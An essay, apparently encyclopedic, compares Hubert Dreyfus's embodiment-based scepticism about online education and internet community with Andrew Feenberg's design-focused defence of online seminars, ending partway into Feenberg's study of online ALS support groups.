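# Andrew Feenberg and Hubert Dreyfus on Computers, Online Education and Embodiment

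## Who were Feenberg and Dreyfus, and what exchange between them is on record?

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) and Andrew Feenberg (born 1943) are American philosophers who wrote about how learning and human company change when they take place through computers. Dreyfus thought people lose something essential when their bodies are not in the same room. Feenberg, who helped run one of the first online education programmes, thought the result depends on how people design the system and who controls the design. Both knew the work of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger well and spent decades at Californian universities. Feenberg also twice co-edited a book containing a chapter by Dreyfus, but the two published very little about each other.

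### Dreyfus

Dreyfus taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s and then at the University of California, Berkeley, for the rest of his career. He spent much of his time there explaining Heidegger and the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty to English-speaking readers. Both belong to phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it. To understand hammering, a phenomenologist starts with what it is like for someone busy hammering, who is thinking about the shelf and barely notices the tool, rather than with the physics of the hammer or the carpenter's brain.

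Embodiment, the fact that people perceive, learn and act through a living body, was the central theme of Merleau-Ponty's work and later of Dreyfus's. Dreyfus made the stronger claim that having a body is a condition of understanding. People see a chair as something to sit on partly because they have knees that bend and legs that tire. Something without a body could store a definition of "chair" and still lack most of what a small child knows about chairs.

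This claim made Dreyfus known far outside philosophy. Brey (2001) recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus* that researchers had announced artificial intelligence as a new science at a Dartmouth College conference in 1956. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that they were working from a false picture of the mind. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, an engineer at Berkeley, added an account of how people become experts.

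Dreyfus's *On the Internet* followed in 2001, while American universities were rushing to offer classes online. Rothfork (2003), in a *Review of On the Internet*, says that the book is mainly about community and that Dreyfus thinks distance education will be training rather than education unless it can foster a real community. Dreyfus revised the book throughout for its second edition in 2009 and added a chapter on Second Life, a virtual world in which users move about as animated figures.

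### Feenberg

Feenberg's father was a theoretical physicist. *The Bursting Boiler of Digital Education*, an interview (Feenberg and Jandrić, 2015), mentions Feenberg's childhood among cyclotrons and nuclear power plants and his adolescent absorption in chemistry. At college he turned to philosophy and studied phenomenology, Heidegger and Western Marxism. He wrote his doctorate under Herbert Marcuse, a member of the Frankfurt School, German Marxist thinkers who tried to explain why revolution had failed in Europe and how mass media and consumer goods kept people compliant. Feenberg's curriculum vitae lists the dissertation as *The Dialectics of Theory and Practice* (1973).

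Marcuse studied with Heidegger from 1928 to 1932 and broke with him for good in 1948 over Heidegger's support for the Nazis. That makes Feenberg one of Heidegger's "intellectual grandchildren", a phrase from the philosopher Iain Thomson's *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology* (2000). Heidegger thus influenced both Feenberg and Dreyfus, but Dreyfus spent his life explaining Heidegger's work, while Feenberg also inherited Marcuse's quarrel with him.

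In the late 1970s Feenberg began working with research institutes in medicine and computing. One was the Western Behavioral Sciences Institute in La Jolla, California, where he and his colleagues started their online programme in 1982 and he wrote his first book on technology. He taught philosophy at San Diego State University, and later held a research chair in the philosophy of technology at Simon Fraser University in Canada.

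That first book, Feenberg's *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), starts from two rival views. On the instrumental view, technologies are neutral tools, and the only question is how much to use them. On the substantive view, which Feenberg attributes to Heidegger and the French writer Jacques Ellul, technology is a cultural force that remakes society whatever people use it for. In Feenberg's example of fast food, an instrumentalist sees a nourishing meal without needless fuss, while a substantive theorist notices that the family no longer sits down together every evening. Feenberg thinks the second observation is deeper, but he complains that both theories leave people only two options, to accept technology as it comes or to retreat from it. He wants the public to help design it.

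Feenberg calls what the public would be changing the technical code, meaning a social interest or value written into the accepted design of a technology. The stock example is the steamboat boiler. In early nineteenth-century America boilers kept bursting. Owners and boilermakers wanted profits, the public wanted safer journeys, and the two sides could not agree on a safety standard until the government stepped in. After that, an engineer who specified a stronger boiler was following good practice, but that practice reflected a decision about what a passenger's life was worth. Feenberg points out in the interview with Petar Jandrić that classrooms have a code too. Schools build them for between 20 and 40 pupils, a size that reflects an ideal of human contact between teacher and class.

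A reader could consistently accept both Dreyfus's thesis about what people are (embodiment) and Feenberg's thesis about what they build (the technical code). This is one reason it is hard to tell from the definitions alone exactly where the two men disagree.

### What each wrote about the other

The earliest recorded connection between the two is the "Applied Heidegger Conference" that Dreyfus organised at Berkeley in 1989. Feenberg (2002), in *Transforming Technology*, notes that hundreds of professionals attended, from nursing and management as well as computing. He cites the conference to support a story about engineers at the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer. They had started a discussion of Heidegger on the company's internal conferencing system because they had lost faith in their own rationalistic assumptions about human beings. Feenberg sees the Berkeley meeting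 as an expression of the same discontent among technical people, and he plainly welcomes it.

The book's index lists Dreyfus only for that page. Feenberg also refers readers to "Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1986)" in an endnote to the same chapter, as one of the starting points in the debate over artificial intelligence. The reference fits *Mind over Machine*, although Feenberg's bibliography omits that book. The only work by Dreyfus it includes is a study of Michel Foucault, written with Paul Rabinow. Neither the page nor the endnote contains any criticism.

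The remark about the conference may date from before 2002. *Transforming Technology* is a heavily revised edition of the 1991 book. Feenberg also published an article with the same title as the chapter, "Post-Industrial Discourses", in the journal *Theory and Society* in December 1990, about a year after the Berkeley meeting.

In 1995 Feenberg and Alastair Hannay, a philosopher at the University of Oslo and editor of the journal *Inquiry*, published the collection *Technology and the Politics of Knowledge*. Feenberg's essay, "Subversive Rationalization", opens the volume. Dreyfus's essay, "Heidegger on Gaining a Free Relation to Technology", comes sixth and is the first of three on Heidegger. The next, by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, is about Heidegger and the design of computer systems. Feenberg and Dreyfus had common allies on computers in Winograd and Fernando Flores. Winograd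 and Flores had written *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, which Feenberg discusses at length in *Transforming Technology*, and Flores later wrote *Disclosing New Worlds* (1997) with Dreyfus and Charles Spinosa.

Feenberg and Dreyfus came closest to arguing with each other through a third person, Thomson. In 2000, *Inquiry* printed a symposium on Feenberg's *Questioning Technology* (1999), in which Thomson objected that Feenberg had turned Heidegger into a fatalist, for whom modern technology has a fixed essence and people can do nothing about where it leads. According to Thomson, Heidegger thought that people now tend to see everything, themselves included, as a resource to be used efficiently, but that this way of seeing arose over time and could give way to another. In support, Thomson quoted the essay by Dreyfus that Feenberg himself had edited five years earlier, where Dreyfus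 says of the modern attitude that "we are not stuck with it". Thomson thanked both Dreyfus and Feenberg for comments on the paper, so each knew something of the dispute.

Feenberg replied to Thomson twice. In the second reply, *The Ontic and the Ontological in Heidegger's Philosophy of Technology* (Feenberg, 2000), he calls Thomson persuasive on several points but not on the major one. Thomson had conceded that Heidegger misjudged particular technologies, but wanted to keep those misjudgements separate from the general theory of how things show up for people in a technological age. Feenberg argued that the misjudgements result from the theory. He also kept the word that had started the dispute, maintaining in an endnote to *Transforming Technology* that it is reasonable to call Heidegger and Ellul fatalistic "despite the protests of their advocates". He cites a defender of Ellul there, but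 not Dreyfus or any other defender of Heidegger.

The importance of this episode is debatable, since it concerns how to read Heidegger and nobody's view of online teaching depends on it. But the sentence that Thomson quotes suggests that Dreyfus was not a technological determinist, at least about the modern attitude to things in general. A technological determinist holds that a technology's technical features fix its social effects whatever its users and designers do. A reader might assume Dreyfus held this view because he was a Heideggerian and a critic of computers.

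*Transforming Technology* doesn't reply to *On the Internet*, though it came out a year after Dreyfus's book and Feenberg had added a new chapter on online education. He dated the preface December 2000, before *On the Internet* appeared, so we can't conclude anything from the lack of a reply.

The two men next appeared together in *Community in the Digital Age* (Feenberg and Barney, 2004), which grew out of a 2002 conference on the internet and community at Harvey Mudd College, a science and engineering college in California. Feenberg and the Canadian political theorist Darin Barney shared a visiting professorship there. In their preface, signed in November 2003, they explain that they wanted a forum for disagreement and tried to avoid proselytising for a single point of view.

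Feenberg and Maria Bakardjieva, a communication scholar, wrote the opening chapter of *Community in the Digital Age*, "Consumers or Citizens? The Online Community Debate", which comes before the book's three parts. The first part has chapters by Darin Barney, the philosopher Albert Borgmann, Dreyfus, Mark Poster and Sherry Turkle, in that order. Dreyfus's chapter, the book's fourth, is "Nihilism on the Information Highway: Anonymity versus Commitment in the Present Age". It applies Søren Kierkegaard's attack on the nineteenth-century press to the internet. A chapter in the 2001 edition of Dreyfus's *On the Internet* has the same title. The volume has no closing section of replies, so it does not present any discussion the contributors had at the conference as an exchange.

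It is unclear whether Dreyfus was there. Feenberg and Barney write that most of the chapters "were debated at this forum" and that they solicited others for the book, but they do not say which chapters were which. Dreyfus may have defended his in front of Feenberg or sent it in afterwards. The reused title does not settle the question, since philosophers often give talks from work they have already published.

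The record of exchanges between Feenberg and Dreyfus appears to end in 2004. Tyler Veak's 2006 collection of essays on Feenberg, *Democratizing Technology*, ends with Feenberg's replies to his critics, who include Borgmann and Thomson but not Dreyfus. In the 2015 interview, Feenberg and Jandrić discuss phenomenology, Heidegger and the state of online education without mentioning Dreyfus.

No direct rebuttal by either man has come to light. If Feenberg did answer Dreyfus by name, the most likely places are *Questioning Technology*, the opening chapter of the 2004 volume, and *Technosystem* (2017). When he defends online discussion, he instead names as opponents Borgmann, the media critics Neil Postman and Mark Slouka, and David Noble, a historian who attacked the automation of universities. Some of them make claims that Dreyfus also made, so an answer to Borgmann on the poverty of online company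 may work against Dreyfus too. But it may not, because Dreyfus had his own reasons, drawn from the body and from the way people acquire skills.

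## Can online teaching take a student beyond competence?

Dreyfus thought online teaching could not take a student beyond competence, at least with the technology he knew. The philosopher Neil Levy, who reviewed Dreyfus's *On the Internet* in 2002, read him as granting that the internet is as good as any medium for the early stages of learning. Dreyfus thought the problems begin later, at the stage he called competence. His reasons come from the skill model, an account of how adults become experts that he and his brother Stuart had been developing since 1980.

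### From novice to expert

In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus (2004) illustrates each stage with someone learning to drive. The novice gets rules she can follow without any driving experience, such as shifting to second gear when the speedometer needle points to 10. Such rules soon prove inadequate, because a car stalls if the driver shifts too early on a hill. With some practice she becomes an advanced beginner and also listens to the engine, shifting up when it sounds as if it is racing. She has to hear that sound a few times to recognize it, because nobody can define it for her.

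A learner starts to become competent when there is too much to notice. A driver leaving the freeway on a curved off-ramp could focus on her speed, the gears, the road surface or how late she is. The competent driver picks one concern, such as whether she is going too fast, and ignores most of the others. She has no rule for choosing, so she feels responsible for the choice. She is relieved if she gets round the curve and shaken if the car starts to skid.

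The proficient driver no longer has to pick. On a rainy day she feels in the seat of her pants that she is going too fast, but she must still decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. An expert takes her foot off the accelerator and presses the brake by the right amount without having to decide. Hubert Dreyfus later added a sixth stage, mastery, for experts who keep trying to improve on the standards of their field.

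On this account, a learner moves from competence to proficiency by caring how her choices turn out, not by reasoning. A learner driver broods over a skid and enjoys a clean exit from a curve, until the right way of seeing a curve simply comes to her. Stuart Dreyfus's main evidence is Patricia Benner's research on student nurses. Benner found that trainees who held back emotionally stopped improving and eventually burned out trying to keep track of all the rules.

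He also describes an experiment with Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan had to add up numbers read to him at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He more than held his own. This is good evidence that an expert can play well without working out each move. It doesn't show how Kaplan got that good, or whether he needed a teacher in the room.

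### Why Dreyfus thought distance learning stops there

Hubert Dreyfus applied the model to students in a lecture hall as well as to drivers. A student interpreting a difficult text is much like the competent driver, because she has to commit to one of several possible readings without a rule for choosing between them. Dreyfus thought that she would learn from the result only if it mattered to her, and that being in a classroom made it matter.

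In class, a student proposes an idea in front of people who will see whether it holds up. *What's Lacking in Online Learning?* (Ward, 2018) closely examines a passage in which Dreyfus says that a student alone at a computer has "no place for such risky involvement". He thought live video would help only a little, since each student would still be anonymous and have no class to impress or look foolish in front of. The teacher's manner also matters, because students of a detached teacher become detached, while a teacher who openly dwells on her own choices encourages students to care about theirs.

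Dreyfus also thought that students learn a style by imitating someone who has one. His example was Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose students copied his way of asking questions and even his gestures. Dreyfus held that this takes day-to-day contact with a master, and that without such contact and committed teaching in person, distance learning "will produce only competence". But he allowed that distance learning could in principle work at every level if telepresence (presence at a distance through a technical link) could one day capture everything essential about being physically present.

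The brothers seem to disagree about embarrassment. Hubert's case for the classroom relies on the student's risk of making a fool of herself, but Stuart says that fear of this is not the sort of emotion that builds skill. He says people build skill by taking responsibility for a choice and replaying it in their minds, move by move. If Stuart is right, an audience is useful mainly because it gets students to take their choices seriously. A student who lies awake over a weak argument she posted to a class forum may already be doing what the model requires.

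### The second edition and the podcasts

In the preface to the second edition, Dreyfus wrote that he had scrapped most of the chapter on distance learning, which had predicted that distance learning would fail and ridiculed its enthusiasts. He kept the argument about risk and involvement. He thought events had proved his prediction right: "It is now clear that distance learning has failed." He said the major universities had given up on it and written off their investments. Ward points out that online education grew considerably afterwards.

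By then Dreyfus had become a popular distance teacher himself. *The iPod lecture circuit*, a Los Angeles Times article from November 2007, describes people who listened to recordings of his Berkeley philosophy lectures, including an Alaskan fisherman who played them while baiting hooks. Dreyfus found the listeners' emails touching and said the chance to spread ideas softened his reservations. He also said a quarter of his enrolled students were cutting class. One of them, who skipped about every third lecture and listened on his back porch, said that even in the large lecture hall "it's not like I'm there with Dreyfus the man".

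Rothfork quotes a similar complaint from a former Berkeley student who took a class with Dreyfus and never got to talk to him. A big lecture offers a student very little risk and no apprenticeship, so by Dreyfus's own standard, much in-person teaching would not take students beyond competence either.

### What happened at La Jolla

In 1981 the director of the Western Behavioral Sciences Institute decided to teach executives over a computer network. Distance students at that time received printed material by mail and had no contact with their teachers or each other. Feenberg (2008), in *The Online Education Controversy*, says he and his colleagues invented online education to add human interaction to distance learning. Their program opened in January 1982 with seven students, or eight according to *The Technical Codes of Online Education* (Hamilton and Feenberg, 2005). The readings still came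 by mail, but the students discussed them by computer conferencing, in which members of a closed group read and answer each other's written messages at different times. They produced hundreds of pages of transcript a month.

The two-year programme consisted of month-long seminars, each led by a university professor. There were no assignments, grades or certificates. The software was so awkward that its "quick reference card" ran to 16 pages. None of the professors had ever taught this way, and their first attempts failed. Hardly anyone answered when a seminar opened with "Greetings! Here we go." and some very general questions. Introductions as long as lectures, followed by challenging problems, didn't get people talking either. The seminars worked once the professors learned to set out the background, reply promptly and pull together what the students had written.

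Enrolment grew to more than 150 people in two dozen countries. The programme ran for about ten years, though it never attracted enough support to meet its costs.

Feenberg concludes that written discussion has advantages of its own. It moves from day to day rather than second to second, so students have time to think, and some who might never have spoken in a classroom share their ideas. Teachers come to understand those ideas much better. But this only works in small classes, and he says "twenty is a good maximum". In his interview with Jandrić, he says that running a forum for 30 or 40 students takes a prohibitive amount of time.

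La Jolla is weaker evidence against Dreyfus than it first appears, because the participants also spent a week together at the institute twice a year. Dreyfus thought that a professor's reaction matters more to students who have met the professor. The students were also experienced executives. We can't infer from their success how a beginner would do without ever meeting anyone from the course.

### Plato, Noble and the managers

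Feenberg traces the suspicion of online teaching back to Plato. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates compares writing to painting. Painted figures look alive but cannot answer questions, and a written text only repeats itself. Feenberg thinks Plato was wrong to think that the medium determines the quality of the conversation. Teachers and students can hold a dialogue in writing, and a person speaking face to face can easily do all the talking. But he thinks Plato noticed a real danger, which is that whenever a new teaching technology appears, somebody proposes to use it in place of the exchange between teacher and student.

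This answers Plato well, since people in an online seminar do reply to questions. It doesn't answer Dreyfus, who could accept that all students get replies and still object that they never see their teacher thinking on his feet.

Feenberg says he was "fighting on two fronts", against humanists who rejected all electronic teaching and managers who hoped to do without teachers. He thought both groups wrongly assumed that the technology could lead to only one result. His example of a manager is William Brody, president of Johns Hopkins University, who complained that a class there looked just as it had in 1900 except for PowerPoint, while car makers had drastically reduced the labour needed to build a car. Brody suggested developing a course once, with plenty of discussion for the undergraduates, and then giving the same material to larger audiences.

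The best-known critic on the other side was David Noble, a Marxist historian who wrote *Digital Diploma Mills* and debated Feenberg in public several times. Noble thought that online education would turn courses into products and professors into cheap labour. Hamilton and Feenberg reply that he mistook one design for the whole technology. They say drill software replaces the teacher, whereas a conferencing system replaces the classroom and still needs a teacher. They call La Jolla "an existence proof of the alternative". That seems about right, but one small programme can't show what most universities will do. Hamilton and Feenberg themselves say that the teaching software universities went on to buy was mainly for presenting material, and that its discussion forums got little attention. This suggests Noble was not far wrong about what was happening, though he may have been wrong about what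 was possible.

Feenberg describes a choice between the factory and the city. Universities that follow the factory model train people for set functions, standardise what they teach and try to cut costs. In a city, people meet others unlike themselves, try things out and develop abilities that no particular job requires. He thinks online education could follow either model, and he admits that the city version wouldn't save money. Dreyfus has a third ideal, closer to a workshop, where an apprentice watches a master work.

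Feenberg and Dreyfus have similar views on automated courses. In the 2015 interview, Feenberg calls the automation of education "an abomination" and dismisses massive open online courses, which put thousands of students in one class, as the latest fad. He notes that nobody proposes to spend the savings on smaller classes. In another interview, *La technologie vient à l'aide?* (Hauck, 2008), he says that charging for material posted online as if it were a course is a swindle. It is as if the public library charged $11,000 a year to lend books and handed out a diploma after three or four years.

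Dreyfus also feared cheap education. Rothfork quotes him predicting a two-tier system in which those who can afford it pay five times as much to be in the same room as their professors. Feenberg sees a similar divide in plans like Brody's, under which the richest universities would keep personal contact while everyone else might have to settle for videos and tests, but he thinks universities can still choose otherwise. He and Dreyfus disagree about small online classes with an attentive professor.

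### A week in a text seminar

Suppose twenty students spend a week discussing Plato's attack on writing in a closed text forum, under their own names. On Tuesday Ana argues that the attack applies to textbooks but not to letters. On Wednesday two classmates object that a letter is just as silent as a textbook until somebody answers it. The teacher had agreed with Ana, but on Thursday she writes that the objection has changed her mind and explains what she had missed. Ana spends Friday rewriting her argument.

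| What Dreyfus requires | What the seminar provides | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A choice that no rule settles | Ana has to decide what Plato's complaint is about | Yes |
| An emotional stake in the choice | She has to defend her argument or give it up | Yes, if she cares about it |
| Risk in front of others | Nineteen people who know her name can reread her mistake all week | Partly, as she can revise before posting and nobody sees her blush |
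| An involved teacher | The teacher changes her mind openly and says why | Yes, though only in writing |
| Imitation of the teacher at work | Students see how she argues on the page, but not her gestures or false starts | Partly for written argument, not at all for a bodily skill |
| Experience of many situations | They discuss one problem | Not in a week, though a longer course could provide it |

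The evidence on risk is mixed. Rothfork, who taught online at a Texas university, reports that his students often felt free to ask questions without fear of sounding stupid. That supports both Feenberg's claim about shy students and Dreyfus's claim that speaking up online is less risky. But Rothfork adds that these students wouldn't risk speaking in an ordinary classroom, so they didn't benefit from its greater risk.

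If the skill model is right, Feenberg's "time to think" also has a drawback. Experts in the model respond without deliberating, while a slow written exchange is practice in deliberating. The lack of practice in responding immediately would be a serious gap in the training of a trial lawyer, who has to answer at once, but it matters much less to a historian, who will spend her career writing slowly.

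### Replies to Dreyfus

Claus Elmholdt, a psychologist at the University of Aarhus, pointed out in his review of Dreyfus's first edition that some people become extremely good at computer games by practising and competing entirely online. Dreyfus would have to say either that they learned the skill from someone in person or that they aren't really experts, and Elmholdt finds neither convincing. He suggests that Dreyfus's examples show only how hard it is to learn something online and then use it elsewhere.

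Ward, in the fullest reply, accepts the skill model but denies that it leads to Dreyfus's conclusion. Merleau-Ponty, on whom Dreyfus relied, described a blind man who feels the pavement at the tip of his cane and no longer notices the cane in his hand. People can learn to perceive through a screen in the same way. The Dreyfus brothers made this point themselves about air-traffic controllers, who see planes rather than dots on a monitor. If a controller can see danger on a screen, a student can presumably find an argument on one exciting or embarrassing. Dreyfus also cannot say that people leave their bodies behind when they go online, because his own view of understanding implies that nobody could do that.

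Ward concedes some losses. A teacher in the room can see when students are baffled or bored and try another explanation. Students pick up each other's reactions, and a fixed time and place helps them commit themselves. Ward wants course designers to make up for these losses as far as they can. The philosopher Michelle Maiese, whom Ward discusses, goes further. She argues that the kinds of learning that transform the learner require people to respond to each other bodily in real time.

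I find Ward's argument convincing against the claim that distance learning *must* stop at competence.

Ward's example is weaker evidence of how far a beginner could get. It concerns a reader whom an online article excites or unsettles, and Ward says that such reactions come from years of praise and criticism by tutors and colleagues. Online material can evidently move someone with that history, but the example doesn't show whether she could have acquired it online. Ward also defines online learning as working through prepared material in one's own time, which Feenberg would refuse to call a course. Feenberg's seminars, where people answer each other, seem a better place to acquire such a history than a recorded lecture.

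In *The internet, identity and intellectual capital*, Petrik, Kilybayev and Shormanbayeva (2014) respond to a different claim of Dreyfus's, that heavy internet use weakens people's capacity for commitment. They argue that people can develop intellectual expertise online without that harm. In their view, Dreyfus confuses a commitment that comes first in how someone lives with one that comes first in what they believe.

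None of these replies helps much with bodily and clinical skills, where Dreyfus's argument is strongest. Rousse and Dreyfus (2021), in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, describe an expert nurse who notices a tremor, or a change in a patient's colour or eyes, and knows before the monitors show anything that his heart may be about to stop. Nobody could learn that from a text seminar, and Feenberg, whose evidence comes from discussion courses, doesn't suggest otherwise.

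Rousse and Stuart Dreyfus also say that learners often get stuck at competence. They blame the comfort of relying on rules and a culture that admires calculation, rather than distance. They think a mentor can help by pointing out and celebrating the moments when a learner sees a situation correctly without working it out. In a subject like philosophy, a mentor could presumably do some of that in writing.

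Feenberg claims that a good online seminar is equivalent to classroom discussion, not that it produces experts. Hamilton and Feenberg report that the La Jolla programme ranked among the top five in executive education, but that is evidence of its reputation rather than of its students' skill. The programme gave no grades, so there are no results to compare with a classroom's. Even comparing exam marks would settle little if students could pass by applying rules, because Dreyfus expected distance students to manage that. A fairer test would give online and classroom students the same unfamiliar cases and compare how well they notice what matters.

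## Is human contact through a computer inherently poorer than meeting in person?

Dreyfus thought that contact through a computer was inherently poorer than meeting in person, for two reasons that apply well beyond the classroom. First, he argued that people can fully trust each other and share a mood only when they are in the same place. Second, he argued that people online can say what they like without giving their names or living with the results, so nothing comes to matter very much to them. Feenberg defended online groups against critics who made similar arguments, and his defence answers the argument about anonymity much better than the one about the body.

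### Presence, trust and mood

Dreyfus thinks telepresence falls short of presence because people get their sense of reality from dealing with things, not from receiving pictures of them. He rejects Descartes's view that people only ever experience the contents of their own minds. If Descartes were right, telepresence would be as good as presence, since a friend on a screen and a friend across the table would both be images in the head. A visitor to a gallery steps back from a large painting and leans towards a small one without thinking about it. Merleau-Ponty described this as the body seeking the best grip on the world. Technology can supply some of that grip, as when a surgeon working through a keyhole incision feels present at the tip of the instruments, provided they respond at once. But Dreyfus thinks people at a distance still lack a constant readiness to cope with whatever turns up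 next.

Dreyfus thinks even more is lost when people interact remotely. David Blair, who had taught both in classrooms and by live video, reported that he could feel a whole class becoming attentive or sceptical, and doubted that any device could let him feel this from a distance. He couldn't even make eye contact over video, because he could look at the camera or at the student's face on the screen, but not both.

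Dreyfus thinks trust suffers too. He means the trust that someone will make sacrifices to look after your interests, not the kind people have in a mail carrier. He says people can trust someone this way only if they have been in a room with that person, who could have hurt or publicly humiliated them and didn't. Investment bankers know that two chief executives need to spend several days together before they will merge their companies, and that video calls aren't enough. Dreyfus suspects that this kind of trust goes back to the security babies feel in someone's arms. He mentions Harry Harlow's infant monkeys, which clung to a cloth dummy mother and shunned a wire one.

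The monkey experiments show that infants need contact, but not that adults who had plenty of it as children can't trust someone they know only by letter. An online group can also pass one part of Dreyfus's two-part test for trust. Its members can't hit each other, but they can humiliate each other in public, and they notice who refrains. Eye contact is difficult on video because of where people put the camera, which engineers can change.

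Dreyfus's statistical evidence came from Carnegie Mellon University, where researchers followed 169 people in 73 households through their first year or two online. The heaviest internet users talked less with their families, saw their social circles shrink, and became lonelier and more depressed. But when the same team followed up with the participants later, most of these effects had faded.

### Dinner in Second Life

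By the time of the second edition, more than eleven million people had signed up for Second Life, and Dreyfus had tried teaching a discussion section there for his podcast listeners. He liked that isolated people could make friends there and that artists made things worth visiting, but he thought nobody could hold a really good dinner party there.

Dreyfus's example of a good gathering comes from the film *Babette's Feast*. The guests bicker at first, until the food and wine put them all in a generous mood. Each guest also senses that the others feel it, and he thinks this shared awareness turns a meal into an occasion. He calls the customs behind such gatherings focal practices, a term he borrows from Borgmann.

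In Second Life, a sad user had to choose a crying gesture for her avatar, or animated figure, and other users had to work out what she meant by it. One resident complained that people used the gesture as a joke 90% of the time. In person, a mood shows in the body and others pick it up directly, without anyone choosing a gesture. Dreyfus explains this by mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a person makes a movement and when they see someone else make it. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much these cells explain. People also catch yawns from films of strangers, so they don't always have to be in the same room for this sort of contagion to happen.

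Dreyfus went on to make a large concession, that moods might one day spread through avatars that copied their users' movements. He called this an empirical question. Users were already unconsciously standing their avatars at the distances they would keep in real life, and Philip Rosedale, who founded the company behind Second Life, told him that its programmers were working on software to copy a user's head movements from a webcam onto her avatar. Dreyfus's argument about mood now applied only to avatars controlled by picking gestures. Headsets that track the wearer's eyes and face have since gone on sale, so researchers could test whether moods spread this way. He conceded much less about touch: "Whatever hugs do for people, I'm quite sure telehugs won't do it."

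### Kierkegaard and the newspapers

The argument from commitment began as a complaint about the press. In 1846 Kierkegaard wrote that his contemporaries were turning into spectators, because newspapers told everybody about everything, including matters they had no part in. Readers formed opinions without having to act on them, so they could go on finding new sides to a question for ever. Kierkegaard called the result levelling, a state in which everything is equally interesting and nothing matters enough to die for.

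Dreyfus (1996), in *Kierkegaard on the Internet*, explains that Kierkegaard feared the public, a phantom in whose name the newspapers spoke, because nobody stood behind its opinions. He minded crowds less, because a crowd in a revolution at least has a passion for something. Dreyfus thought Kierkegaard would have seen the internet as "the hi-tech synthesis of the worst features of the newspaper and the coffeehouse". Anyone could join a discussion group without knowing anything about its subject, talk for as long as they liked, and never have to do anything.

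Kierkegaard described three ways of life in which people try to make something matter. In the aesthetic life, they pursue whatever is interesting. Dreyfus's example is the web surfer, who can always click on something new but ends up bored because he can't tell what is important. In the ethical life, people set themselves serious tasks, and Dreyfus admits that the internet can help by providing information. But because they choose their commitments freely, they can also drop them freely, and online groups are very easy to leave. In the religious life, something such as a faith, a cause, a vocation or a lover takes hold of a person for good and determines what matters to her. She may still lose it, and Dreyfus thinks her life can't have this meaning without that risk.

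Dreyfus compared the internet to a flight simulator, which captures everything except the risk. He thought it possible but "highly unlikely" that people would find a lifelong commitment, such as love, through a chat room, though online dating has since made that ordinary. Nat Goldhaber, an enthusiast whom Dreyfus quotes, objected that people could become so invested in a Second Life identity that they risked rejection, embarrassment and even financial collapse. Dreyfus agreed, but replied that people were attracted to Second Life because it was free from such risks, so anyone who wanted them might as well look for them in the real world.

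Much of Dreyfus's complaint has little to do with computers. Judge William, Kierkegaard's spokesman for the ethical life, could already revoke his choices in the 1840s. Dreyfus's standard is also very high. In *Anonymity versus Commitment* (2002), he held that only the religious stage makes meaningful learning possible, which would rule out most classrooms as well as most websites. *A critique of Dreyfus's Kierkegaardian analysis of the internet* (2018) rejects this standard and argues that an online relationship can be authentic without bodily presence or an ultimate commitment. That seems right, since plenty of good offline friendships involve no ultimate commitment either. The more modest part of Dreyfus's complaint is harder to dismiss, because people do behave worse when nobody knows who they are and they can leave without consequences.

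### Feenberg and Bakardjieva's reply

Feenberg and Bakardjieva (2002), in *Community Technology and Democratic Rationalization*, reply to Borgmann, Postman and Slouka, whose complaints resemble Dreyfus's. Feenberg (2017), in *Online Community and Democracy*, quotes Borgmann's remark that people severed from their network are "insubstantial and disoriented". He also quotes Slouka, who saw some computer technologies as "an attack on reality as human beings have always known it", a more alarmed version of Dreyfus's worry about telepresence. Postman thought online groups lacked the obligations that hold a real community together, which is close to Dreyfus's point about commitment.

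Enthusiasts made equally sweeping claims. In 1978 Roxanne Hiltz and Murray Turoff predicted that computer networks would promote equality between the sexes and revive democratic debate. Later writers expected cities to empty as people moved to electronic cottages in the woods. Feenberg and Bakardjieva think that critics and enthusiasts both mistake features of particular software for features of computer communication in general. Someone who had seen only chat rooms full of invented names might conclude that networks encourage people to hide, while someone who had worked with colleagues in a closed conference might conclude that they bring people together.

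This is a charge of technological determinism, and it only partly fits Dreyfus. He did generalise from chat rooms, blogs and Second Life. But he also says that each new use of the internet comes as a surprise, and that the internet tends to undermine serious commitments but doesn't prohibit them. He attributes that tendency to the safety that he thinks draws people online. His evidence in the Second Life chapter is largely the official guide, which advertised an escape from real life. People who go online for other reasons may not behave as he expects.

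Feenberg and Bakardjieva list four minimum conditions for software to support a community. Bounding lets a group close itself to outsiders, so members know whom they are talking to. Tracking shows how far each member has read. Archiving keeps a record that members can go back to. Warranting ensures that people keep the same identity over time and, in most groups, that it is really theirs. People in a meeting room get the same things from a door, a glance round the table, the minutes and each other's faces, but online somebody has to build them into the software.

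Users can also change what a system is for, which Feenberg and Bakardjieva call creative appropriation. Feenberg describes how the French government distributed six million free terminals for its Minitel network in the early 1980s so that people could look up phone numbers and train times. Hackers added instant messaging, which soon became the network's most important use, mostly among people looking for dates and sex. This is good evidence against strict determinism, because the designers hadn't planned it. It is weak evidence against Dreyfus, who could have cited these exchanges between strangers as examples of the poorer contact he had in mind.

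Bounding and warranting are a better answer. In a closed group with stable names, a member who posts something false or cruel has to face the same people the next day. Anonymity is therefore a design choice rather than an inherent feature of computer networks. Members can still leave easily, but so can members of in-person groups such as choirs.

Feenberg goes too far when he writes that "Not technology but character determines behavior online." He cites surveys in several countries which found that internet users' ethical assumptions online closely resemble their everyday ones, but what people say about their ethics in a survey is weak evidence of how they treat strangers. The need for warranting also counts against his claim, since nobody would need it if character alone determined behavior.

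None of the four conditions requires people to be in the same room. A group could satisfy all four and still have nothing like the mood at the dinner in *Babette's Feast*.

### The ALS patients

Feenberg's confidence in online groups owed a lot to a study of people with ALS that he and his colleagues published in 1996. ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis) is a fatal disease that gradually takes away the ability to move and usually to speak. Feenberg obtained long transcripts from two online groups. One was the ALS Digest, a kind of journal written mostly by its readers. It had over 800 subscribers, mainly patients, caregivers and doctors, who exchanged advice on voice synthesisers, reports from people in drug trials, and news of who had died. The other was a discussion forum on Prodigy, a commercial network. Dozens of patients and caregivers took part, and about 500 people read it. Feenberg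 describes its tone as warm and friendly.

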